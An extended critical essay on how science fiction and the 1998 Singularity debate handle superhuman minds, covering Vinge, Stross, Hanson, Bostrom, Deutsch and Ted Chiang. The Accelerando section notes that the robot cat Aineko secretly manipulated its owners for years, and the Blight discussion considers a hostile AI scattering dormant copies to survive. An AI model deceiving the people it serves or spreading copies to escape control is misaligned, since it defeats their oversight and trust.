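Conditions also change gradually within a zone. In the middle of the Beyond, a ship can jump a thousandth of a light-year ten times a second, or 36 light-years an hour. The ship has to compute each jump, which takes longer the deeper it goes, so it slows down. The change affects people too. Pham Nuwen, a human trader, once sailed towards the core with a captain who expected to find advanced civilisations there. He remembers his crew at the edge of the Depths, fiddling with the life support at "about IQ 60".

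A Power that wants something from the lower zones must use tools that still work there. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) quotes a character who compares the lower zones to a deep ocean. The beings at the surface can't effectively reach the creatures in the abyss, though they do fish, and their poisons sometimes drift down.

Vinge therefore sends the plot downwards. Human researchers wake a hostile Power, the Blight, in the lower Transcend. One family escapes with something that can hurt it and crashes on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond. The planet's inhabitants, the Tines, are dog-like animals that reach human intelligence only in packs, and their technology is medieval. The rescuers are Pham Nuwen, two intelligent plants on wheels and a librarian. They would be hopeless in the Transcend, but the Blight's fleet has to follow them to where its advantages are smallest.

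### How the Powers appear

*A Fire Upon the Deep* opens with the narrator wondering how to describe what is coming: "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a close reading, takes this to be Vinge asking how to narrate superhuman minds at all.

Vinge nevertheless depicts such a mind for one chapter. The researchers are exploring an archive billions of years old, and they unknowingly build the Blight by following its recipes. Vinge conveys the Blight's growth by describing how it experiences time. As it nears maturity, each hour is longer than all the time before, then each second is, and within about ten seconds it changes more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years. That is some thirty billion times the human pace, which makes the Blight faster but not necessarily a better thinker. The few thoughts Vinge gives it are easy to follow.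 It is indignant that mere humans have fooled it, and then it panics and searches itself for poison.

After this chapter, readers learn about the Powers mainly by hearsay. Scholars in the Beyond study them in a field called Applied Theology, and everyone else argues about them on a galactic network much like the newsgroups of 1990. Malevolent Powers of a known type, the "Class Two perversion", turn up about once a century and last about ten years, and the experts assume from these past cases that the Blight is another. They are wrong, and their mistake gives it time to spread. This approach lets Vinge use Powers in the plot without describing them, since he has to invent only what people believe about them.

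The characters get to know one Power, Old One, through Pham, whom it has had revived from a wreck to serve as its agent. Ravna Bergsndot, the librarian, goes out with Pham one evening and finds that Old One has been talking to her through him. Brown calls him a kind of human net terminal. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge explains that in his first draft Ravna was a secret agent with an alien companion. He had got as far as the fall of Relay, the communications hub where Old One meets her, before he decided that the story was too weak. Rewriting the companion as Pham gave him "a direct witness" on the nature of the Powers. A witness can be useful even when confused, which helps an author who doesn't know the answers either.

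When a Power does give its reasons, they are ones a human could have. In io9's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be “very obvious”*, Vinge paraphrased a scene in which a Power declines to help. It compares itself to a homeowner who would rather put up with a neighbour poisoning the plants than get into a shooting match. Readers can take this as a simplification for humans, but nothing in the scene requires a superhuman author.

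The Blight then attacks Relay and kills Old One. In its last moments, Old One tells Ravna, through Pham, that the experts have misjudged the enemy and that Old One itself can only guess at the truth. Vinge never describes the moves in their fight. He shows that the Blight is formidable by reporting that Old One lost, much as one might show that a chess program is strong by reporting that its opponent lost.

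As it dies, Old One forces knowledge and instructions into Pham's mind, which the scholars call "godshatter". SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep* notes his fear that he will become Old One's tool as the godshatter becomes active. He stares at a tracking display for hours, and neither he nor Ravna can say what the plan is. On the Tines' world he connects himself to Countermeasure, the device the family carried away from the archive. Vinge does not describe the connection itself. The Slow Zone then surges outward for thousands of light-years, swallows the Blight, and kills trillions of people whose civilisations depended on machines that no longer work.

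*An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* complains that readers spend 95% of the book guessing what Countermeasure does and then get the answer in about two sentences. *CountermeasureAndGodshatter* (2004) reproduces a passage from the climax in which Vinge again admits the limits of description. His narrator says that nobody in the Slow Zone or even the Beyond could describe Pham's last minutes, and tries metaphor instead. Pham and Old One stand on a vast beach where the grains of sand are planets and stars, and the sea has drawn back before a wave.

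Old One's plan turns Vingean uncertainty into a plot. Ravna can be fairly sure that the plan is meant to hurt the Blight, but she has no idea how. Readers have only Vinge's word that the plan is brilliant. It works but does terrible harm, and no reader can tell whether a greater mind would have found a less harmful way.

### The Blight's mistakes

The Blight is a superintelligence, yet it loses to a librarian, and the defeat needs explaining. An author may intend a character's mistake or fail to notice it, and Vinge clearly noticed most of the Blight's mistakes.

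The Blight's first mistake is to let the family escape. In the opening chapter it discovers that someone other than the humans had carefully installed blind spots in it from the beginning. Two minds that had woken up in the laboratory's network hid Countermeasure on the family's ship and used a larger ship as a decoy. The Blight seems to have lost to whoever set the trap rather than to the humans, which is a sensible way to let a superhuman character fail.

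The novel's physics explains much of the Blight's later clumsiness. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* points out that the Blight operates in the Beyond, where it lacks some of its abilities. When it seizes the decoy ship, the agents it sends aboard are less intelligent than people because the ship's hardware is too primitive.

The Blight's choice to control its empire from one region is harder to excuse, and *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* calls it a rookie mistake. The Blight learns in the first chapter that a poison brought it down once before. It destroys the copies of the poison it can find, but by the time its fleet is chasing the rescue party, it evidently suspects that something got away. Even if it has forgotten what the poison does, the obvious precaution would be to scatter dormant copies of itself as widely as possible. It ought to know that this works, since it came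 back from a dormant copy in an archive. Vinge may have had a reason he didn't give, but only the plot seems to explain the choice, because the heroes' one weapon has to be enough to defeat the Blight.

Vinge defended his portrayal of the Blight by ranking it low among the Powers. He told io9 that it was "a bottom feeder", one of the few that try to make a living at the border of the Transcend, and not a high-performance superbeing. That excuses many of its blunders, but it fits awkwardly with the death of Old One, a Power that the Blight consumes. It also means that the only Power whose thoughts Vinge depicted was, by his own account, a weak one.

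### What each device costs

Keeping the superhuman minds out of the story leaves a question that the author can't answer. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Brierson finds Marta's murderer but never learns what happened to the human race. Solving the murder makes this less frustrating for readers who want an answer. Otherwise the device is easy to use. The novel needs the bobbles but no special theory of intelligence, and it contains hardly any superhuman decisions for readers to fault. The device is difficult to use twice, though. The Korolevs hope that their new civilisation will eventually have a Singularity of its own, so a sequel in which they succeeded would again face the problem of depicting superhuman minds.

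The critic John Clute admires the cap on minds because it allows for many more stories. In his introduction to the 2020 edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he writes that Vinge was the only writer then reviving space opera who built a galaxy truly fit for telling stories in. Clute traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region that had been dulling every brain on Earth.

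The Zones depend on invented physics that Vinge himself didn't believe. In a 2009 interview with the convention Norwescon, he called them "just a fiction to make these stories possible". He told io9 that they rested on a magical assumption and had nothing to do with the real Singularity, and that in reality we are probably all in the Slow Zone. Taken literally, that last remark would rule out the superhuman machines he was forecasting, so he was presumably referring to the speed-of-light limit.

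Vinge invented the Zones, so he could also change the limits they set. He told Blaschke that they were "very tunable", and he ends the novel by adjusting them. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* jokes that Countermeasure might be a signal to the author to come and fix the galaxy.

The prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, thousands of years earlier, and has no superhuman minds. In Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999), Vinge described its setting as the universe he thought most people believed in, where computers never get past a certain level and nobody can solve very large software problems. The characters know nothing of the Zones and call the things they can't have, such as artificial intelligence, the "Failed Dreams". Walton (2011) observes in *A Finite Future* that this makes the book cheerful, and tragic only to readers of the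 first novel, who know that Pham is heading the wrong way when he sets off for the core in search of something better.

To keep this universe consistent, Vinge had to leave out anything like the Internet. He told Salon that readers would otherwise wonder why an earlier age had a better network than the one in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Walton lists automatic translation among the things that his Slow Zone civilisations can never have, but *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* notes that we already have it. One society in *A Deepness in the Sky* replaces AI with enslaved human specialists because it considers software too rigid and uncreative. The same review finds that less plausible now than it was in 1999.

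### Did the Singularity make the future unwritable?

Vinge's problem became a problem for science fiction as a whole. Locus, the genre's trade magazine, wrote in 2008 that his 1993 paper had been hugely influential among writers, many of whom used it as a starting point. Others became cautious, and *Superhuman Imagination*, Reason's 2007 interview with Vinge, reported that many of the genre's top writers were unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead.

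Retreating to the near future was also risky. Vinge set *Rainbows End* (2006) in about 2025, with humanity on the brink of something transformational, and spent about five years writing it. He told *Locus* he had worried that events would make the book look silly before he even handed it in. Part of the plot concerns a scheme to digitise a library by shredding the books, and he was well into it when he heard that Google was digitising libraries too.

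Sullivan wrote his newsgroup post because of what he called a Singularity backlash. His example was James Nicoll, who was asking for optimistic hard science fiction set in space in the near future, with no Singularity. Sullivan pointed out that people were tired of different things. Some objected to everybody vanishing in an afternoon, and others to immortality and copied minds. Sullivan thought readers who objected to enhanced intelligence itself would have trouble if they still wanted scientifically serious fiction, because there were several ways to enhance intelligence and at least the genetic one looked feasible.

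The best-known jibe, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from a character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998). Sullivan pointed out that the nerds in that book turn out to be right.

Walton reread *Marooned in Realtime* to prepare for a panel at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention called "The Singularity: Are We Getting Any Closer?" According to io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, she told the audience that the Singularity wasn't going to happen and that nobody had made any real progress towards it. She compared the forecast to noticing that people went from 30 miles an hour to 400 in fifty years and concluding that they should now be travelling at the speed of light.

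Her complaint about fiction doesn't depend on her forecast, which has aged badly. She worried that if writers believed the Singularity was inevitable and nobody could imagine life after it, they would stop writing about the future. She granted that Vinge had written excellent books within that constraint, as poets do within the sonnet's, but "a sonnet is not the only poem you would want to write". Two years later, in *A Finite Future*, she called the Singularity "completely kooky" but credited Vinge's belief in it with producing one of the coolest universes ever.

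The novelist Robert Charles Wilson told the same audience that science fiction writers ask where technology is going, and that the Singularity is only one answer. He is surely right that a novelist may pick another. Walton's worry applies to writers who, like Vinge, think that picking another would be dishonest. Even they have plenty of options, judging by the SF Encyclopedia, which lists ways of writing around the event. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, an ancient revolt led to a ban on thinking machines, and in Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a few people are immune to the change and can watch it. Other authors end their stories before it happens.

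### *Accelerando*

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a set of linked stories about three generations of one family, follows the decades in which the machines overtake people instead of skipping them. Between scenes, Stross reports on the state of the solar system, including how much of its matter has been turned into computers. By the later stories, minds descended from human software are taking the inner planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around the Sun.

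Charles Stross's *Accelerando* tells its story through the Singularity, but the SF Encyclopedia observes that the main characters witness it from outside and stay essentially human, even though they can copy themselves and come back from the dead. The family also keeps moving away from it, first to Saturn and later to another star, while the new minds take over the space near the Sun. Stross invents no physics to cap intelligence, but he uses distance from the Sun much as Vinge used the Zones, to keep places where people can go on having a story because the great minds are absent.

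The new minds do not appear directly, and readers know them by the missing planets and by an economy that no ordinary human can take part in. The exception is Aineko, the family's robot cat, which starts out as little more than a toy and gradually becomes far cleverer than its owners. Aineko is an example of the superhuman in disguise, one of the ways round the problem that Vinge lists. It talks like a sarcastic person, and Stross eventually reveals that it has been manipulating the family for years. Readers have to take most of the manipulation on trust because they learn of it only after it has worked.

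## The 1998 debate on whether the world after superintelligence can be described

Vinge and Stross hid the most intelligent minds in their fiction so that they would have a story to tell. Vinge also thought that nobody could describe the real future beyond the Singularity. He used this idea as a plot device in *Marooned in Realtime*, but his 1993 paper presents it as a forecast, so other people can check his reasons for it.

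The economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the idea ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. Two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would transform human life.

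Most of the critics were sympathetic. The novelist David Brin (2000) compared the Singularity to earlier enthusiasms for nuclear power and space colonies, then said he believed in it anyway because the alternative was too awful. Vinge noticed that the critics mostly did not raise the older doubt that anyone could build a machine as clever as a person. Instead, they attacked the claim that the world after superintelligence cannot be described.

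### Several claims under one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for three different things:

- **Verticality:** technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

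Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom wasn't at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he thought that building it into the definition created "a mental block". Unpredictability is a very strong claim because it means that people cannot know what the later world will be like, not just that they know little about it now. If that were so, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

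This doesn't refute the claim, which could be unwelcome and still true. But it does make it hard to maintain that the world after superintelligence can't be described while also giving advice. Vinge more or less conceded this when he wrote that, if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and another of the commentators, had his own list of meanings, which the writer Damien Broderick relayed. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which things get too strange for people to predict or understand.

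The Wall and the Transcension are easy to confuse, but the Wall concerns only what forecasters know, so it gives no reason to expect godlike beings who rewrite the laws of physics. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it is so overwhelming. He complained that too many discussions of it end with someone declaring that nothing can be predicted, much as a believer might end an argument by invoking the will of God.

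### What Bostrom thought he could predict

Bostrom made some predictions of his own, including that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason, but the usual one is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy.

This contradicted Vinge, who had suggested that the sky looks empty because alien civilisations have become too weird for anyone to interact with. If Bostrom is right, weirdness cannot explain the empty sky, because a sphere of rebuilt stars should be visible however strange its builders are. It would also follow that no civilisation within sight of us has started one, and Bostrom needed to explain why.

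He also expected that if several superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. A trader that wants the most for its money won't knowingly pay double, whatever it is buying. But Bostrom suspected there might be only one superintelligence, in which case this prediction would not apply.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal, the track hypothesis, was that the values of the first superintelligences' makers would determine the far future. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, so people should be able to influence what those minds want. With very advanced technology, those minds could then reshape the world to match. Each plausible value defines a track, and once history is on one, it continues to the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. To forecast the far future, you would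 need only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when somebody builds the first superintelligence.

The argument's weak point is its reason for keeping the list of possible values short. Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, since intelligence doesn't determine motive. But he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. He also allowed that a serious mistake could produce a mind with unintended values, so the list has to include any values its makers might install by accident. The future might still follow a fixed course, but knowing this wouldn't help a forecaster much.

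Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the right track could find it very hard to work out, say, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and might have no idea what it would feel like to live in it. He accepted that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting much of what posthumans do.

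### Limits that bind any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen approached the question by considering what no mind could do, but he first asked what counts as a prediction. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A future is unpredictable in the strong sense only if you have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen found it ridiculous to suppose that people would know so little about the world after superintelligence.

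People can at least rule some things out. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a good reason to think that faster-than-light signals are impossible even for a superintelligence. In 1982, two groups of physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. They needed only facts known since the 1920s. So a superhuman mind might face many more limits that people could prove today if they looked for them.

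Vinge had once suggested, possibly through a character, that after the Singularity people could have anything they could state as a goal and measure. He granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. Nielsen conceded that such limits aren't very interesting. He wasn't sure that anybody could say much about the politics or economics of a post-Singularity world, given how badly people forecast their own.

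### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge's comparison with goldfish drew the most criticism. Hanson objected that it relies on ranking all minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought understanding depended on whether a mind could think abstractly at all and how much it knew about minds in general. Goldfish don't understand people because they don't understand anything abstractly, whereas people do and can also draw on sciences of the mind. If the best new minds needed concepts that nobody yet had, Hanson saw little reason why people couldn't invent those concepts or have them explained.

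He added that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, and saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

The programmer Hal Finney took the animal comparison seriously. Insects probably understand nothing, but they have a sort of working model of the world, and it works quite well for dealing with human beings. A butterfly treats any large animal as a threat, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive among people. Finney thought that people might similarly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything that goes on in them.

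But insects got their models from evolution, over a very long time in which those with bad instincts died. People would have to deal with the first superintelligence without any such practice.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but for five or ten years he had found a less extreme picture increasingly plausible. Most human thought is unconscious, including much of what people call creativity. A superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, but an enormously more capable unconscious. It would look a lot like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge called this "fairly imaginable", and it is, although a writer would still have to supply the intuitions.

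Yudkowsky was less consistent. In his comment, he answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But later that year, in *Singularity Analysis*, he published what he called educated guesses about the answer (Yudkowsky, 1998).

### What was left of the claim

Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that once it exists, progress will become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In a later message to the list, he added that this placed no restriction at all on what the later world would be like. He enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after saying that he had no business doing so.

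Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word. He decided the real disagreement was about speed. Most thoughtful people would accept that in a billion years our descendants may be very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

Vinge supported his claim about speed mainly with another analogy. Natural selection can test a design only by trying it in the world, while people can test one in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and he expected computers to be faster still. Hanson replied that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years even though brains got no faster, and that computers had been getting faster for decades without increasing growth much. Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity",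 argued that superintelligences would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and get others to cooperate.

The speed matters to anyone who wants to describe the result, since a slow change gives people time to learn. Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where you stand, and he thought it had already arrived for most people. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see only a horizon. But he compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. The child includes the embryo in some sense, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo could now just see a bit further.

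By the end, Hanson concluded with some exasperation that Vinge meant little more than that big changes will follow once superhuman minds exist. That is slightly unfair, since "less understandable" partly describes what kind of changes they will be. But Vinge never gave a way to measure how understandable they would be, so the mild claim is defensible largely because nobody could show it to be wrong.

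### Could people follow an explanation?

Unpredictability concerns what people can work out in advance. Whether they could understand every idea that a superintelligence patiently explained to them is a separate question.

*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes an argument by Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, that superintelligent minds would not be incomprehensible to people. People who expect artificial intelligence rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Sullivan found it incoherent to rely on the thesis to build a mind and then suppose that the mind goes beyond it. He thought a superintelligence would differ from a person as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He added that he might never know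 if he was wrong.

The physicist David Deutsch gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In outline:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A superintelligence is a physical object, so a universal computer could do whatever it does.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation too, one step at a time.
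4. People can also create new explanations, and nothing in their make-up restricts which ones. Deutsch calls them universal explainers.
5. So a superintelligence can surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to make up for both.

Steps 1 to 3 are about computing and are fairly well supported. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who ran Deep Blue's program by hand would produce its moves without learning why they were good. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which no theorem about computers proves.

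Deutsch can point out that people have worked out how stars shine with brains that evolved among hunters and gatherers. But the record of human discoveries is biased, because nobody can list the ideas that people have failed to have.

He also argues that a realm which only superhuman minds could explain would be no better than the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow, since calculus is beyond dogs and isn't supernatural. Deutsch, like Hanson, would answer that people have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't. That may well be right, but one threshold is no evidence against a second. The best reason to doubt a second is that computation doesn't seem to have one, so the argument again depends on whether understanding is like computation in this respect.

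When somebody likened people facing posthumans to children facing adults, Hanson replied on the list that understanding adults is a child's full-time job, and that nearly all children succeed at it. But they succeed partly by growing adult brains. If people likewise needed superhuman brains to understand posthumans, they would have to become superhuman first.

### Explanations that take too long

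Even if Deutsch is right, he concedes a lot with "only speed and memory." Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years, so an explanation of 260 billion words would take a hundred such lifetimes to read.

A hundred people could divide the explanation among themselves. Each would understand one part, but none would see why the conclusion follows. Hanson counts this as understanding, and firms build airliners in much this way, but it isn't what people usually hope for when they ask for an explanation.

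The usual remedy is to shorten the explanation. People name a complicated thing and then use the name, so a student can use "prime number" without going back to counting pebbles. The Riemann proof has already become far shorter. This works when an idea can be divided into parts that make sense separately, and nobody knows whether every idea can.

*Re: The Singularity*, a message on the list, argued that slow understanding still counts as understanding. Its example was an old computer trying to crack codes that a far newer one changes every day. By the time the old computer cracked a code, it would be out of date, but "it would still be understanding".

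Deutsch can fairly say the same of the 260 billion words, since someone who lived long enough could finish them. They are understandable in the sense his argument requires. That doesn't help a novelist, because neither the author nor any reader will reach the end.

### The eleventh-century reader

The best-known argument on the other side is that a superintelligence's solution might depend on rules people haven't discovered. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where we don't know all the rules of a domain and might not recognise a superintelligence's solution even if we saw it beforehand. Its example is an eleventh-century person looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner.

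An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold. The eleventh-century reader could see tubes and a fan in the drawing. But without knowing how pressure affects temperature, the reader would have no reason to expect cold air from the machine, even after studying every part of the design.

The reader had only a blueprint, however, without an explanation. The reader's brain was much the same as a modern student's, and with a good teacher and a few months of physics, the reader would probably follow the design. So the example shows that people can fail to recognise a solution, which is compatible with Deutsch's claim that they could learn to understand it. Arbital's argument requires only the failure to recognise, because it is about people who have to judge a machine's plan before the machine carries it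 out.

How much this matters depends on the subject. In mathematics, people wrote the rules, so a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody understood it. Arbital classes human psychology as a rich domain, the kind most likely to contain rules we don't know.

Arbital also asks how well people in the tenth century could have set limits on twentieth-century technology. They would have done badly, and anybody who repeats Nielsen's exercise could make the same mistake. Modern physics has passed much stricter tests than medieval physics did, so the speed of light is probably a real limit on a superintelligence. But nobody has comparable grounds for setting a limit on what it could talk a person into.

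In *why do people think humans are stupid* on LessWrong, DragonGod asked whether anything would stay beyond human understanding even after a billion years. One commenter replied that nobody needs the answer to judge the risks of artificial intelligence, or for any other practical purpose. Another observed that a medieval lord watching somebody make gunpowder would have no idea what was going on, although the gap in knowledge was small. The lord could have learned chemistry, but that would not help him once the shooting started.

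### What a writer could describe

Fiction has more room than practical planning, because an author can give the characters as long as they need.

If Unpredictability were true, a writer could describe nothing after the Singularity beyond what physics dictates, and would have to end the story at that point or hide the minds, as Vinge did. A novelist who accepted Bostrom's position could describe the large-scale history, including the spread of colonies, the bargains between rivals and whatever single value the galaxy's matter is used to serve, but would have trouble describing an ordinary afternoon. On Hanson's view, the writer could also describe how the minds work in general terms.

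Deutsch's view allows a novelist the most, since a superintelligence in the story could explain its best ideas and a human character could eventually understand them. But the author would still need to have the explanation. Deutsch also holds that nobody can foresee knowledge that people have yet to create. On that view, part of every future society can't be predicted, with or without superintelligence, so the novelist faces about the same limit as under Vinge's law.

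A writer who takes the eleventh-century reader as a model has an easier job, because the story can show the machine, the cold air and the baffled people around it without stating the rule that makes it work. But readers can't tell such a machine from magic, so they have to take the author's word that there is a rule.

Vinge attached to his replies to the critics a short essay that tried to describe the world after superintelligence. He had written it for a British science fiction convention in 1996, and he introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He took as models bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and business corporations, which merge and split while the losers' knowledge survives. He imagined billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that would combine to work on a huge problem and then break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for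 jobs that involved moving about. Competition between them would rarely be a matter of life and death, since the losers would go on taking part. The essay describes in some detail how such minds might be organised, but it has no characters, and Vinge did not have to write any of the minds' thoughts.

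## "Understand" and Golem XIV: superhuman minds that speak for themselves

Vinge's essay only described superhuman minds, but two other writers let such a mind speak for itself, which is close to what Campbell had said nobody could do. "Understand" (1991), by the American writer Ted Chiang, has a narrator whose intelligence keeps rising. *Golem XIV*, by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, consists largely of lectures by a computer. Lem's task was a good deal easier, because he only had to show a mind explaining things to people who can't keep up, while Chiang had to show one thinking.

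### A narrator who keeps getting cleverer

Leon Greco, a designer of holograms, nearly drowns and falls into a coma. Doctors revive him with hormone K, an invented drug that replaces damaged neurons, and it leaves him cleverer than before. The commentary *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* identifies the rule that worse damage brings greater enhancement. In SuperSummary's account, Leon starts to read faster and do several things at once, asks himself "is there a plateau", and gets more injections as part of a study. Later, on the run from the government, he takes a fourth dose. He convulses, bruises himself and bites his tongue, but the dose raises his intelligence far beyond any human level.

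Campbell thought a superhuman character needed a childhood. Leon is an adult with amplified intelligence, the kind of character Vinge was unable to write, but his injections serve the same purpose as a childhood. Chiang increases Leon's intelligence one dose at a time, so readers get used to believing him before they can no longer check his claims.

Chiang also changes the prose as Leon becomes more intelligent. The best-known example of this method is Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns Charlie Gordon, a janitor with a learning disability, into a genius, and the spelling mistakes in his reports gradually disappear. Keyes could show most of Charlie's rise directly because Charlie starts out much less intelligent than Keyes. Leon is articulate from the beginning, so Chiang has much less room to show improvement this way. Leon's early scenes have fear, jokes and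 conversations with doctors, while the later ones have few conversations and many abstract statements about "gestalts", patterns that the mind grasps as a whole. Leon sounds more remote as a result, but this isn't evidence of superhuman intelligence, since any competent author can write that way.

Leon finds gestalts, or hidden order, in one subject after another. Chiang reports Leon's delight in this order but doesn't tell readers what it is.

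Chiang does the same with Leon's private language. Languagehat's *Chiang on Language* quotes the passage in which Leon says he is designing a new language because he has reached the limits of ordinary ones. He goes back to logic for its basic units and wants one dialect to cover all of mathematics. Each statement would be an enormous diagram that the reader takes in at once. Leon decides that a printed page is too clumsy for the language and the human voice too slow, which gives Chiang a reason to include no examples of it in a printed story.

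People have long wanted a language like Leon's. Chiang discussed the search for a perfect language in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025), and in the seventeenth century Leibniz hoped for a notation that would settle arguments by calculation. Leon's success is what makes him superhuman, but readers have only his word for it.

His control over his body and mind is more convincing. Leon can regulate his own pulse and muscles, observe and change how he thinks, and steer strangers through tiny signals in his voice and posture. People can already do a little of all this, so Chiang only has to imagine more of it. This is roughly the naturalist's approach that Harris recommended. But it looks more like a superpower than like thinking. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* compares Leon to Bruce Banner, the scientist who becomes the Hulk, and to the wizard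 Gandalf returning from the dead.

### The duel with Reynolds

Leon finds out from the stock market that he has an equal. Shares he owns in five companies fall, and the companies' ticker symbols can be rearranged to spell GRECO. Chiang spells out this step, and a reader can follow it easily because five letters have only 120 possible orders. The hard part is noticing which five companies to look at among thousands, and readers see only the result of Leon doing that.

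The sender is Reynolds, another patient who took the hormone. He wants to save the world, whereas Leon cares about beauty and improving his own mind, and they fight to the death. Each tries to damage the other's brain through the senses. Leon has prepared for this, but he loses to a single spoken word, "Understand". Reynolds has already arranged for Leon to have a series of experiences, each harmless by itself, that together form a fatal pattern. The word prompts Leon to put them together, and grasping how the attack works kills him.

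Chiang explains the principle well enough for a reader to admire it, though he doesn't say what the pattern is. This is probably the best superhuman move in the story, but a clever person thought of it. Chiang could take as long as he liked and plan the fight backwards from the word, so the scene is better evidence of speed superintelligence than of quality superintelligence.

The decision to fight is harder to believe. One man wants to contemplate patterns and the other wants to improve the world, and two people of ordinary intelligence might well have agreed to leave each other alone. Perhaps neither could safely trust the other. But the plot required a duel, and a reader can't tell whether two superhuman minds would have had to fight.

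Readers have been generous to the story. David's Book World, a review blog, says it shows why Chiang has the reputation he does. A student post, Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand*, is also favorable but objects to the way the hormone produces intelligence by adding synapses, the connections between neurons. Blake, in an open letter to Chiang, asks whether somebody who knows nearly everything is therefore wise. The question suits Leon, who has little interest in other people and dies in a fight he could perhaps have avoided. Chiang may well have intended Leon to lack wisdom, in which case the mistake is the character's rather than the author's.

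### Crumbs from the table

Nine years later, Chiang (2000) wrote about superior minds without showing any. His one-page story in the journal *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table", is now better known as "The Evolution of Human Science". It has no characters and takes the form of an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years.

All new science in this world comes from metahumans, people whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which an ordinary brain can't receive. The journal prints translations that puzzle even the most brilliant humans. The remaining human scientists work on interpretation, and the editorial describes three kinds:

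- Some decipher metahuman publications. Experiments have recently confirmed one reading of some papers on the genetics of tissue matching, which by then were ten years old.
- Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, with no hope of making rival products.
- A few study metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have detected strange neutrinos from a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a portable detector that is itself a metahuman device they don't understand.

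Chiang has to invent only what people would do about metahuman thoughts they can't follow, not the thoughts themselves, and he can draw on what archaeologists and translators do. His picture of how people would respond has also proved a fairly good forecast. Within days of the Riemann proof's release, Rubinstein was drafting a guide to it for human readers.

The editor ends by proposing research into a therapy that would let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually. He suggests that metahumans might not think to look for one, because their advantages make them unaware of human concerns. A sceptical reader will suspect that the metahumans thought of it long ago and had reasons not to pursue it. The story works on either reading, because the editor is human and may be fooling himself. If a metahuman narrator had missed the same idea, the oversight would have looked like Chiang's mistake.

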